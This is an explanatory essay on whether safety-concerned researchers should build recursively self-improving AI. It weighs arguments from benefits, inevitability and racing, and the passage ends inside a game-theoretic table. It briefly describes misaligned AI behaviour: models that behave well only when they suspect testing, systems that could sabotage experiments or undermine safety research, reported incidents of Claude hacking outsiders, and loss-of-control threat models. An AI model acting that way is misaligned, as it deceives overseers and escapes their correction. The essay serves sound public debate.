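# Should researchers who expect a high risk of catastrophe build self-improving AI?

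## The question and the people who face it

Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. Several companies pursue it, and some of the people who lead the work also think it could end in disaster. One of them is Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, who started the company Recursive Superintelligence in early 2026 with the entrepreneur Richard Socher and others. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $650 million within a few months. The founders want an AI that poses its own research questions, answers them and learns from every round. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says that he takes the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) "extremely seriously"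 and has lost many nights' sleep over them. He continues because he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, thinks somebody will build such systems anyway, and hopes to use them to make AI safer.

That answer is good only if builders can keep such systems under control, others would build them if Clune didn't, and people with a company at stake can judge its dangers well. Clune is not unusual in pursuing this work despite its risks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that anyone is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence and explains why he steers the company's research towards self-improvement.

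### How an AI model is made

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous number of repetitions, until the model does well on its training tasks. Pachocki describes the product as "grown more than designed": nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, and nobody can fully describe how the finished system works. The human labour goes into everything around the adjusting, roughly in this order:

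1. Researchers decide what to try, such as a new training method or a different mix of data, and which projects get the scarce computing power.
2. Engineers turn the idea into code. They also assemble the data and build the practice environments in which a model will attempt tasks.
3. They run experiments, usually on small models, to see whether the change helps. They fix bugs, interpret odd results and drop what fails.
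4. The company puts the successful changes into one large training run, which staff watch for crashes and unwanted behaviour. The model first learns to predict text. Later it attempts tasks and earns a reward for good attempts, a method known as reinforcement learning.
5. Staff evaluate the finished model, testing what it can do and how it behaves, and the results suggest what to try next.

AI can take over parts of every step, though not equally well. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, academics and officials. It divides the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses and design experiments, and research engineers, who write code, watch runs and collect data. AI helped most with the engineering. One participant from a leading company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments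 for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Companies also use models to filter training data and grade answers, tasks that once took human judgement.

Choosing what to work on has been harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (mid-2026) that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Both companies are describing their own products. Anthropic suspects that models will eventually acquire "research taste", as they have other abilities they once lacked.

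Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that the larger gap is in AI's ability to judge whether its own inventions are any good. An AI that can't do this may stall after one loop of self-improvement.

### Partial and full self-improvement

Developers disagree about what counts as "recursive self-improvement." Some use the term for any contribution that AI makes to the next model, and others only for AI that improves itself with no human help, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which meets the looser definition, but nobody has achieved the stricter one. It therefore helps to distinguish partial self-improvement, in which AI does much, perhaps most, of the work while people choose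 the directions and judge the results, from full self-improvement, in which AI designs, builds and trains its successor without human involvement.

The difference matters for speed. A process can go only as fast as its slowest parts allow, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Even if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the whole process would go only ten times faster if people still took as long as before on the remaining tenth. A version of this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. Full self-improvement would remove the human limit, and the pace would then depend on computing power and how efficiently the systems use it.

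An intelligence explosion is a period in which self-improvement makes AI progress much faster than before, for example years of progress in months. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over a growing share of research, each improvement makes it better at the remainder, and eventually the whole pipeline runs without people. This requires that no lasting bottleneck appears, and workshop participants disagreed about whether one would. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a much earlier plateau. Participants as a whole broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

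The danger is that such a process might weaken human control over AI. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or reliably direct a system. Toner and colleagues write that automated research could turn misalignment into loss of control because people would see less of how each new model came about and have less time to react. Anthropic adds that misalignment is rare in today's models but could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It also says that well-aligned models might solve the problem themselves or be wise enough to stop.

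Catastrophe means human extinction, the permanent loss of human control over the future, or deaths in the millions. If a company lost control of one system for a week and then recovered, that would be alarming but not a catastrophe. A catastrophe also doesn't require misalignment, since an obedient system could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Three decisions

People who argue about "building self-improving AI" are often arguing about different choices: whether to work on such systems at all, how fast to go, and whether to remove people from the process so that AI sets the directions and judges the results. A person could support the work but oppose rushing it or removing people, or could accept partial self-improvement as fast as possible but reject full self-improvement at any speed.

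Clune defends working on self-improving AI, but his essay gives no view on pace or on how much of the research people should keep doing themselves. Pachocki addresses all three questions. He directs OpenAI's research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, the most capable level of AI. He does not think that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice, and favours slowing down as much as confidence in safety requires. He also wants people to remain part of the improvement process.

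Different people make these choices, too. A researcher can decide whether to take or leave a job. A single company only partly controls the pace, and Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer would change who leads and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Human oversight may shrink without anyone deciding to remove it, if AI produces more work than people have time to read. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as rapidly as they can. The answers are therefore hard to separate in practice. A company that does this work to stay at the frontier has to keep pace with its competitors, and the faster it moves, the more progress it gives up by waiting for each human check.

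### Good's proviso and Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a paper on an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expected the machine to be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*). This condition is odd because the instructions for control would come from the machine that needs controlling. OpenAI similarly hopes that an automated researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. In both cases, people would have to trust the machine's advice before it had helped them make it trustworthy.

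Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, started out trying to build it. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (May 2000), he announced a guide to making a self-improving or "seed" AI. He assumed in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that this AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. That July he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI.

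His early confidence came partly from a belief that a superintelligence would be moral, which he later argued against in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he traces the change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a fixed outcome. Comparing this effect with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process steers towards whatever goal it is given and has no inherent tendency towards a moral one. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

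In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that by late 2002 he knew he had to stop and say he did not yet know how to build self-improving AI. He blames the delay partly on status, because researchers who hoped to build human-level AI had little respect for anyone not ready to write code. The deeper problem was that failure had never felt real to him. He, too, used to say that a project that slows down for safety will lose to projects that ignore it. He came to suspect that people who say this strongly fear being beaten but hardly feel the possibility that their own mistake could kill everyone. He adds that being the best available project is no protection, because a project can be better than its rivals and still fail.

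This is one man's recollection, written about six years later, and he admits in the companion essay that he is unsure of the order of events and the years. He had no working system to halt when he changed his mind. His remark about the curve does not refute Clune, because a careful builder might lower the overall risk and still leave it intolerably high. But this is a first-hand account from a builder who had elaborate arguments for going ahead and meant them to allow for a fundamental mistake. He later decided that they had seemed persuasive only because he did not understand the problem.

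The change was also narrower at first than his later reputation suggests. In 2002 he decided not to proceed until he knew it was safe, but he kept the goal of building self-improving AI and turned against it only years later. The institute kept its official purpose until 2006. A later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes an institute that aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

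### Where the developers stand

As of December 2026 the main developers had taken these positions:

- Anthropic delegates a growing share of AI development to Claude, says that full self-improvement is not inevitable, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.
- OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.
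- Google DeepMind is exploring whether models can go on learning after their training ends, as its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*.
- Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company xAI improved its Grok models, ABC News reported.
- Among the newer companies, Recursive Superintelligence makes self-improvement its whole purpose, and Mirendil, which investors value at $1 billion, tells the public not to fear it, according to Wright (2026), in *Don’t Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil*.

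OpenAI has the most specific target, an automated researcher. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI says that people would still supervise it, so the stated goal is partial self-improvement. But the system would choose some of the research questions, a task at which people still have the clearest advantage.

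METR, an evaluator independent of the AI companies, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. It also reviews developers' risk assessments, including Anthropic's analysis of the danger from automated research (METR, 2026).

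## Reasons for building despite the risk, and the objections

Clune's three reasons for carrying on are the benefits, inevitability and safer AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, adds a fourth, which is that a careful company at the frontier can draw its rivals towards safer practice. Both men put the benefits first, but that argument depends heavily on the claim that others would build the technology anyway.

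### Benefits, consent and the cost of delay

Clune starts from suffering that already exists: children dying of leukaemia, parents with Alzheimer's disease, people without clean water or healthy food. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence could relieve most of this suffering, by curing diseases and creating great abundance.
2. The good it does will probably outweigh the harm.
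3. Therefore it is worth developing, and self-improving AI is a way to develop it.

Clune gives no probability for a catastrophe, so nobody can check the weighing in the second premise. He expects massive disruption even if things go well, and thinks society would have to rethink how it distributes resources.

Amodei came to AI from biology, where he had hoped to find treatments for diseases that affected him and his family. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he expects great gains in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of life. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build the systems and how governments regulate them, so he objects to comparing AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. His version of the second premise is therefore that the benefits outweigh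 the risks if the builders do their work well.

One objection is that the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. A person may accept a dangerous operation for herself, but not on behalf of her neighbours. Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote about Amodei's plans, says Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else over whether Häggström lives to 65. He finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Some people inside the industry share the objection. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks no private company, including Anthropic, should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human.

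Nobody can ask eight billion people for consent, and a rule that required it would also forbid dams, airports and ordinary driving. People accept those risks partly because they are small and partly because a public authority limits them. Neither is true of self-improving AI at the odds Carlsmith gives. A workable version of the objection therefore requires some public decision before anyone goes ahead. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. According to Futurism's *Steves Unite*, about 64% of Americans in the institute's own polling thought that nobody should build superintelligence until it is shown to be safe or controllable, and only 5% favoured rapid, unregulated development. An advocacy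 group ran that poll, and Americans can't consent for anyone else, but the results give builders no reason to assume that the public supports them.

Critics also doubt that the benefits require superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Gizmodo, calls it "completely unnecessary" and thinks controllable AI tools could deliver the benefits more reliably. He doesn't show that this is true, and it is surely truer of some benefits than others. A narrow tool might find a drug for one cancer, whereas Clune hopes for cures for all diseases. But Clune compares superintelligence only with the world as it is, not with narrower tools or with reaching the same technology more slowly. Almost any powerful technology would look worth the risk under that comparison.

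The usual reply is that waiting kills people too, and they have not consented to wait. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence for decades, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a risky operation and a slow decline. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then the launch raises average life expectancy whenever

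(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would put the highest acceptable risk at one-third. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, an option few critics of the present race demand. A year's delay would lose about 62 million lives if superintelligence would have saved them all. That is less than 1% of the people alive, so a year of safety work that cut the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point would be expected to save more lives than the delay lost. Bostrom also considers timing and finds that a delay is often worthwhile when the initial risk is high, though usually one of less than ten years. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then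 pause briefly before full deployment, but that requires the builders to still be able to hold the system back.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who now exist. He notes that in earlier work, where he also counted future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The surgery comparison also doesn't answer the consent objection, because a patient chooses the risk for himself, while a few researchers would impose this one on everyone, including people who had refused it. Bostrom does establish that delay would harm people and that critics who want a delay should say what it will achieve.

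Carlsmith accepts that the benefits are serious but concludes that they do not justify the present risk, whoever takes it. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it instead. If he is right, Clune's first argument is not enough without the second.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Clune believes it is inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI, and concludes that the best thing he can do is help make it safe. Written out in full, the argument needs a premise that he leaves unstated:

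1. Others will build self-improving AI whether or not Clune does.
2. How well it turns out depends on how careful its builders are.
3. Clune and his colleagues will be more careful than the people who would otherwise have done the work, and this will do more good than their added speed does harm.
4. Therefore he should take part.

The main difficulty is with the third premise. A new participant brings ideas, staff and money, and adds to the competition existing companies face. The defence works better for an ordinary employee than for a founder. When a company fills a vacancy, the second-best applicant might have done nearly the same work, so the person hired may add little speed. Clune helped start a well-funded company, and it is much less clear that someone else would have founded a similar one. He could reply that one more company hardly changes the pace of such a large field, but he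 would then have to explain why it would make a noticeable difference to the field's safety. It might, if safety methods spread between companies more readily than other discoveries do, but that needs evidence.

Another weakness of the first premise is that "others will build it anyway" can be true for every builder separately and false for the builders as a group. If five companies are able to build self-improving AI and each is convinced that the other four will continue, each is right that withdrawing alone would not prevent it from being built. All five could prevent it by stopping together, yet they all continue, and each can point to the others as proof that it was inevitable. The journalist Derek Thompson made a similar point in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), where he imagined a later species reading the AI companies' warnings and concluding that the people who wrote them were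 "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice".

Recognizing the trap does not free a company from it, because a builder who withdraws alone may simply leave the field to people who worry less. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge, but he doesn't think this implies that Anthropic should shut down by itself in the actual world. The clear way out, in principle, is for coordination and enforcement to keep everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint and thinks Anthropic should be ready to support it.

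People who build self-improving AI only because others would should welcome an enforceable halt that covers everyone, and should put some effort into bringing one about. Anthropic meets this standard in part. In June 2026 it asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Amodei wants laws that limit speed to prevent full self-improvement. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first and partly because of the benefits. He would therefore object to a general halt even if one were possible, so he needs the argument from benefits to succeed on its own. Clune does not say in his essay whether he would welcome a halt.

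Even if the forecast is correct, "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for most wrongs. A guard who beats a prisoner is still guilty if the next guard would have beaten him just as hard. Clune has a better defense, since he says that his taking part makes the result less harmful. He is more like a guard who takes the post in order to strike more gently. Some people would still refuse the post because they believe certain acts are wrong whatever others do, while others would take it, but only if they had good reason to think the prisoner would be better off.

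### Taking a job at a company one thinks dangerous

Carlsmith applied this reasoning to himself before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or helping cause, human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face that risk.

He still tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. Frontier developers can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of it, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, but admits he is less sure than he would like.

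Even if the company does harm overall, Carlsmith does not think that settles whether he should work there, because a person can do good work inside such an organisation. He knows people at worse companies who he thinks are right to work there, judged both by the likely consequences and by ethical theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

Carlsmith takes seriously several objections to jobs like his. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which exposes them all to the same mistakes, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem. A company can also restrict what its staff say in public. He agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he would need approval only for writing about his own work there, and says that if he cannot write as he wishes, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Colleagues who share an outlook can also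 change a person's views, and so can a salary or company shares. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford both to leave and to see Anthropic's shares fall. These precautions are sensible, but only he can tell whether they work, and a person whose views have shifted may not notice.

Jacob Coxon came to the opposite conclusion. Thompson reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, then resigned in September 2026. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving super intelligence and gambling with our lives".

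Coxon and Carlsmith had different jobs as well as different opinions. Coxon specialised in training new models on vast amounts of data, which makes them more capable, while Carlsmith went to work on how a model should behave. The claim that one careful person makes the result safer is more plausible for Carlsmith's job than for Coxon's, though both jobs help Anthropic sell a better product.

### Amodei's Race to the Top

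Amodei has long defended Anthropic's existence with what he calls the "Race to the Top". The argument has four steps:

1. A company that builds powerful AI carefully can show that responsible practices are workable.
2. Its rivals will copy these practices, because published safety methods are free to use and because recruits, customers and the press reward companies that adopt them.
3. The safety that the whole industry gains in this way outweighs the danger that the company adds by speeding things up.
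4. Therefore the company lowers the total risk, compared with a world in which it did not exist.

Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate such effects because the effects, like market forces, are spread over many small decisions.

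Amodei distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Fortune (2026), in its report on Coxon's resignation, describes that other theory, in which a company tries to beat its rivals because it expects none of them to act as responsibly. The two are easy to confuse because both give a careful company a reason to stay ahead. If the rivals adopted good practices, Amodei's goal would be met, but a company that trusted nobody else would still want to win.

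Amodei concedes the main objection. He says the Race to the Top works better for a leader, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a company close behind the leader might keep a good part of its influence while doing less to push the frontier forward. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei told a critic, Nathan Calvin, in October 2026 that the effect is hugely greater at the frontier. He described this as a lesson he had learned repeatedly, but gave no estimate of how much influence a company would lose by staying a few months behind.

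His other evidence is a list of decisions that cost Anthropic money. The company backed a Californian AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of one model, Mythos, and does not sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, agrees that such choices were costly and doubts they were cynical, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them.

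If every item on the list was a real sacrifice, the list would show that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, which supports the first step. The second and third steps are about what other companies did in response, and whether that was enough to make up for a faster race. Testing them would require comparing cases in which a rival adopted a safeguard only because Anthropic had with some measure of how much Anthropic's progress sped up that rival's. Amodei's hiring story is one such case, though he is an interested party, and he offers no measure of the speedup.

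Some of what Anthropic shares could also be useful to both regulators and competitors. In September 2026 it announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Anthropic encouraged competitors to publish similar figures. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) points out that the announcement gave other developers and the public some insight into Anthropic's progress. A regulator could use such a figure to judge how near full self-improvement is, but a competitor could use it to justify automating more of its own research.

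### What could make Anthropic stop

Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is sensible because his other reasons for continuing also depend on safety. If nobody could build AI safely, it would bring neither the benefits he hopes for nor any advantage over an authoritarian state.

But hardly any evidence could show that building AI safely is impossible. If a model deceived its overseers, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it had trained that model badly and should try another way. The lack of a method today also doesn't prove that nobody will find one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also says that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according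 to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). These are his personal judgements, but he is one of the people best placed to make them. Anthropic has carried on building, so a risk above 10% and the lack of a plan are evidently compatible with believing that safe AI is possible.

A promise would be easier to test if it depended on what Anthropic can show at a given time. For instance, the company could promise not to hand over more of its research to Claude unless its monitors reliably caught models that staff had trained to sabotage experiments. It could also require that a fix that removes a deceptive habit from one model work in the next, more capable one. Repeated failure would show that Anthropic did not know how to build safe AI, which is reason enough not to go on, even if it would not prove that safe AI is impossible. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy,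 which sets out the safeguards or assessments that different capabilities call for, used to contain a commitment closer to this kind, but the company dropped its unilateral promises to pause in a February 2026 revision.

It also matters who would notice the evidence. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with much the same access as employees. They could see a bad result at first hand and would have no financial stake in explaining it away, but they could not make the company act on it. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should unilaterally drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so, given the commercial and institutional momentum.

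### Using self-improvement to find failures

Clune also argues that open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new and varied solutions without a fixed end point, are good at finding things that people have not thought of, including an AI model's weaknesses. The methods that drive self-improvement can therefore also reveal where a model goes wrong, and its developers can then repair it.

Clune cites three pieces of work by himself or his colleagues at Recursive Superintelligence. Rainbow Teaming automatically generates varied prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Automated Capability Discovery uses a model to explore what models can do, which may turn up abilities that nobody had tested for. In Foundation Model Self-Play, models invent new strategies by playing against one another. Clune says these methods find surprising capabilities and failures in frontier models, and help developers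 understand the weaknesses and patch them automatically.

The examples support the conclusion that automated search is useful for testing, but they don't show that anyone needs to build self-improving AI to get this help. All three methods examine or test models that already exist, and a laboratory could use them while people made every decision about the next model. Even a search that finds a thousand failures can also miss others. This matters more as models become able to recognise tests, since a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested would pass.

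Another objection comes from earlier articles that Clune himself co-authored, which point out that open-ended algorithms carry special risks because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them. The creativity that makes such an algorithm good at finding faults would also make it hard to predict as a designer of AI. Clune cites these articles as proof that he takes the danger seriously, and they are, but they are also a reason not to rely on the method.

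Carlsmith spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he could find for the larger version of this hope, in which AI systems work out how to make superintelligence safe. He became more pessimistic as he did so. He says the plan relies either on luck, meaning that aligning superintelligence takes no rapid advance in scientific understanding, or on AI systems finding the solution themselves. Without that luck, people would depend on AI systems they had little experience with, and would find the systems' work harder and harder to check. Some of those systems might be trying to undermine the research. Researchers also could not proceed by trial and error, because nobody could recover from the failures that matter most.

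He does not conclude that the help is worthless. Even a long halt would mostly give safety researchers more time, so someone would still have to do the research, and AI may speed it up. Amodei likewise expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. It will take experiments to find out whether AI can do safety research that people can trust. If it can, there is a good case for using it this way as soon as possible, but that would not yet justify letting AI design its successors.

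### The charge of inconsistency

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such AI and that it could concentrate power in few hands. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to appeal to investors, employees and the public while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

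The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it describes a "disconnect" between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the center objects in particular to Anthropic warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

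Two of the signatories run the Future of Life Institute, and they went further in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Max Tegmark, its chair, calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on this issue and says its executives "wear two faces", warning of extinction in public while pressing ahead and boasting to investors in private. Anthony Aguirre, its president, says the company should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. He had earlier told reporters that making AI research fully autonomous was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

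Tegmark's contrast between public and private is partly right. The Future of Life Institute cites a leaked document from 2023 in which Anthropic told investors about an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". But its more recent evidence comes from Anthropic's own announcements and the public filing for the sale of its shares. By 2026 Anthropic was openly describing both the danger and its progress, which weakens the charge of secrecy but not the charge of inconsistency. The writer Cal Newport makes the second charge bluntly, objecting that employees of an American company say they are building something like a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping.

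Amodei had answered a similar list of complaints a month before the statement. Calvin had contrasted Anthropic's calls for caution with its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and the loss of its unilateral commitments to slow down, among other things. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei treated the first two as ordinary business that predated his call to slow the frontier. He defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility, but agreed that the company could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. He wrote that much of what Calvin criticised followed from the Race to the Top, and that Anthropic had never hidden this.

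That last point is fair, because a builder can warn about a technology and develop it without contradicting himself. A government may want no country to have a certain weapon, yet prefer having it to being the only country without it. It will then argue for a treaty and keep arming until it gets one. Anthropic's reasoning is similar. One can think it mistaken, but it is consistent if the company's beliefs about its rivals and about how careful it is are true.

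An inconsistency between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct doesn't show which of the two is wrong. A doctor who smokes and tells patients not to is a hypocrite, but the advice is still good. Anthropic could become consistent by no longer building the AI or by no longer warning about it. The signatories would not all choose the same remedy, since they include both campaigners for a worldwide pause and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings while disagreeing about whether the warnings are true. If building self-improving AI is wrong, it is wrong because of the risk and the lack of consent, and it would be just as wrong for a company that had never mentioned safety.

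The charge does bear on the premises about character, because both Clune's second argument and the Race to the Top depend on the builder being more careful than its rivals and staying careful when that requires sacrifice. If a company withdraws a pledge as the danger approaches, that is evidence against this, whatever its reason, while the sacrifices on Amodei's list are evidence for it. How much care is enough depends on how hard it is to control very capable AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good to people who expect its present methods, carried out well, to solve the problem, but that the situation looks grim for every developer to people who expect the problem to go well beyond such methods. On that second view, Anthropic could keep all its promises and be more careful than all its competitors, and still build something it could not control.

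## What decision theory and models of races imply

The argument that others will build self-improving AI anyway compares two futures, one in which a careful developer takes part and one in which it stays out. A small model makes the comparison explicit. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let

- *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer takes part,
- *s* be the chance that others build the technology anyway if it abstains, and
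- *q* be the chance of catastrophe if they do.

Assume that there is no catastrophe if nobody builds. Abstaining then carries a risk of *s* × *q*, and on risk alone taking part is better only if

*p* < *s* × *q*.

Suppose taking part carries a 10% risk of catastrophe (*p* = 0.10). If the developer abstains, others will build with probability *s* = 0.9, and their building would carry a 15% risk (*q* = 0.15). Abstaining then carries a risk of 0.9 × 0.15 = 13.5%, so the developer should build. If *s* is only 0.6, abstaining carries a 9% risk and the developer should stay out. The answer flips when *s* falls below two-thirds, even though the developer thinks its own project is just as dangerous, because the decision also depends on its forecast of what others will do.

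A developer's estimate of *p*, high or low, therefore doesn't by itself show whether it should quit or carry on. A developer who puts *p* at 40% can defend taking part if it is sure that others would otherwise build with a 50% chance of disaster. A developer who puts *p* at 1% can't defend taking part on these grounds if its rivals would almost certainly stop when it did.

### How taking part changes the odds

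*p* is easy to underestimate because it has to include catastrophes that rivals cause, even after a careful developer joins the race. Suppose the careful developer's own system has only a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rivals' systems still have a combined chance of 13.5%. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 16%, which is worse than abstaining. To bring the total down to 10%, the developer's presence would have to cut the rivals' risk roughly in half, to about 7%. The developer might do this by persuading rivals to adopt its safeguards, or by building self-improving AI first and using it to protect people from their systems.

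Taking part can also make each of the three numbers worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to work on alignment, draw resources away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. These effects raise both *p* and *q*. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing also makes opponents more likely to race, which raises *s*. A developer that predicts today that others would continue without it could be right partly because of its own earlier results, which may have shown competitors what was possible and investors what it was worth.

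### When a rival faces the same choice

The small model represents the rivals' behaviour as a fixed number, while game theory treats them as people making the same decision. Conitzer (2026) takes the game-theoretic approach in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, after attending a workshop where some participants described self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In such a game, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, both end up worse off than if neither had.

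His game has two players, and each either starts self-improvement or doesn't. A player gets a benefit of 1 only if it starts its own process, and each process does expected damage *r* to each player. If only one player starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both start and the damages add up, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

Conitzer works through three values of *r*, and his formulas give the boundaries between them. He also considers the opposite assumption, that two processes are no more dangerous than one. This would be true if, for instance, such processes either always end humanity or never do, and nobody knows which.

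| Damage *r* | If damages add up | If two processes are no worse than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects |

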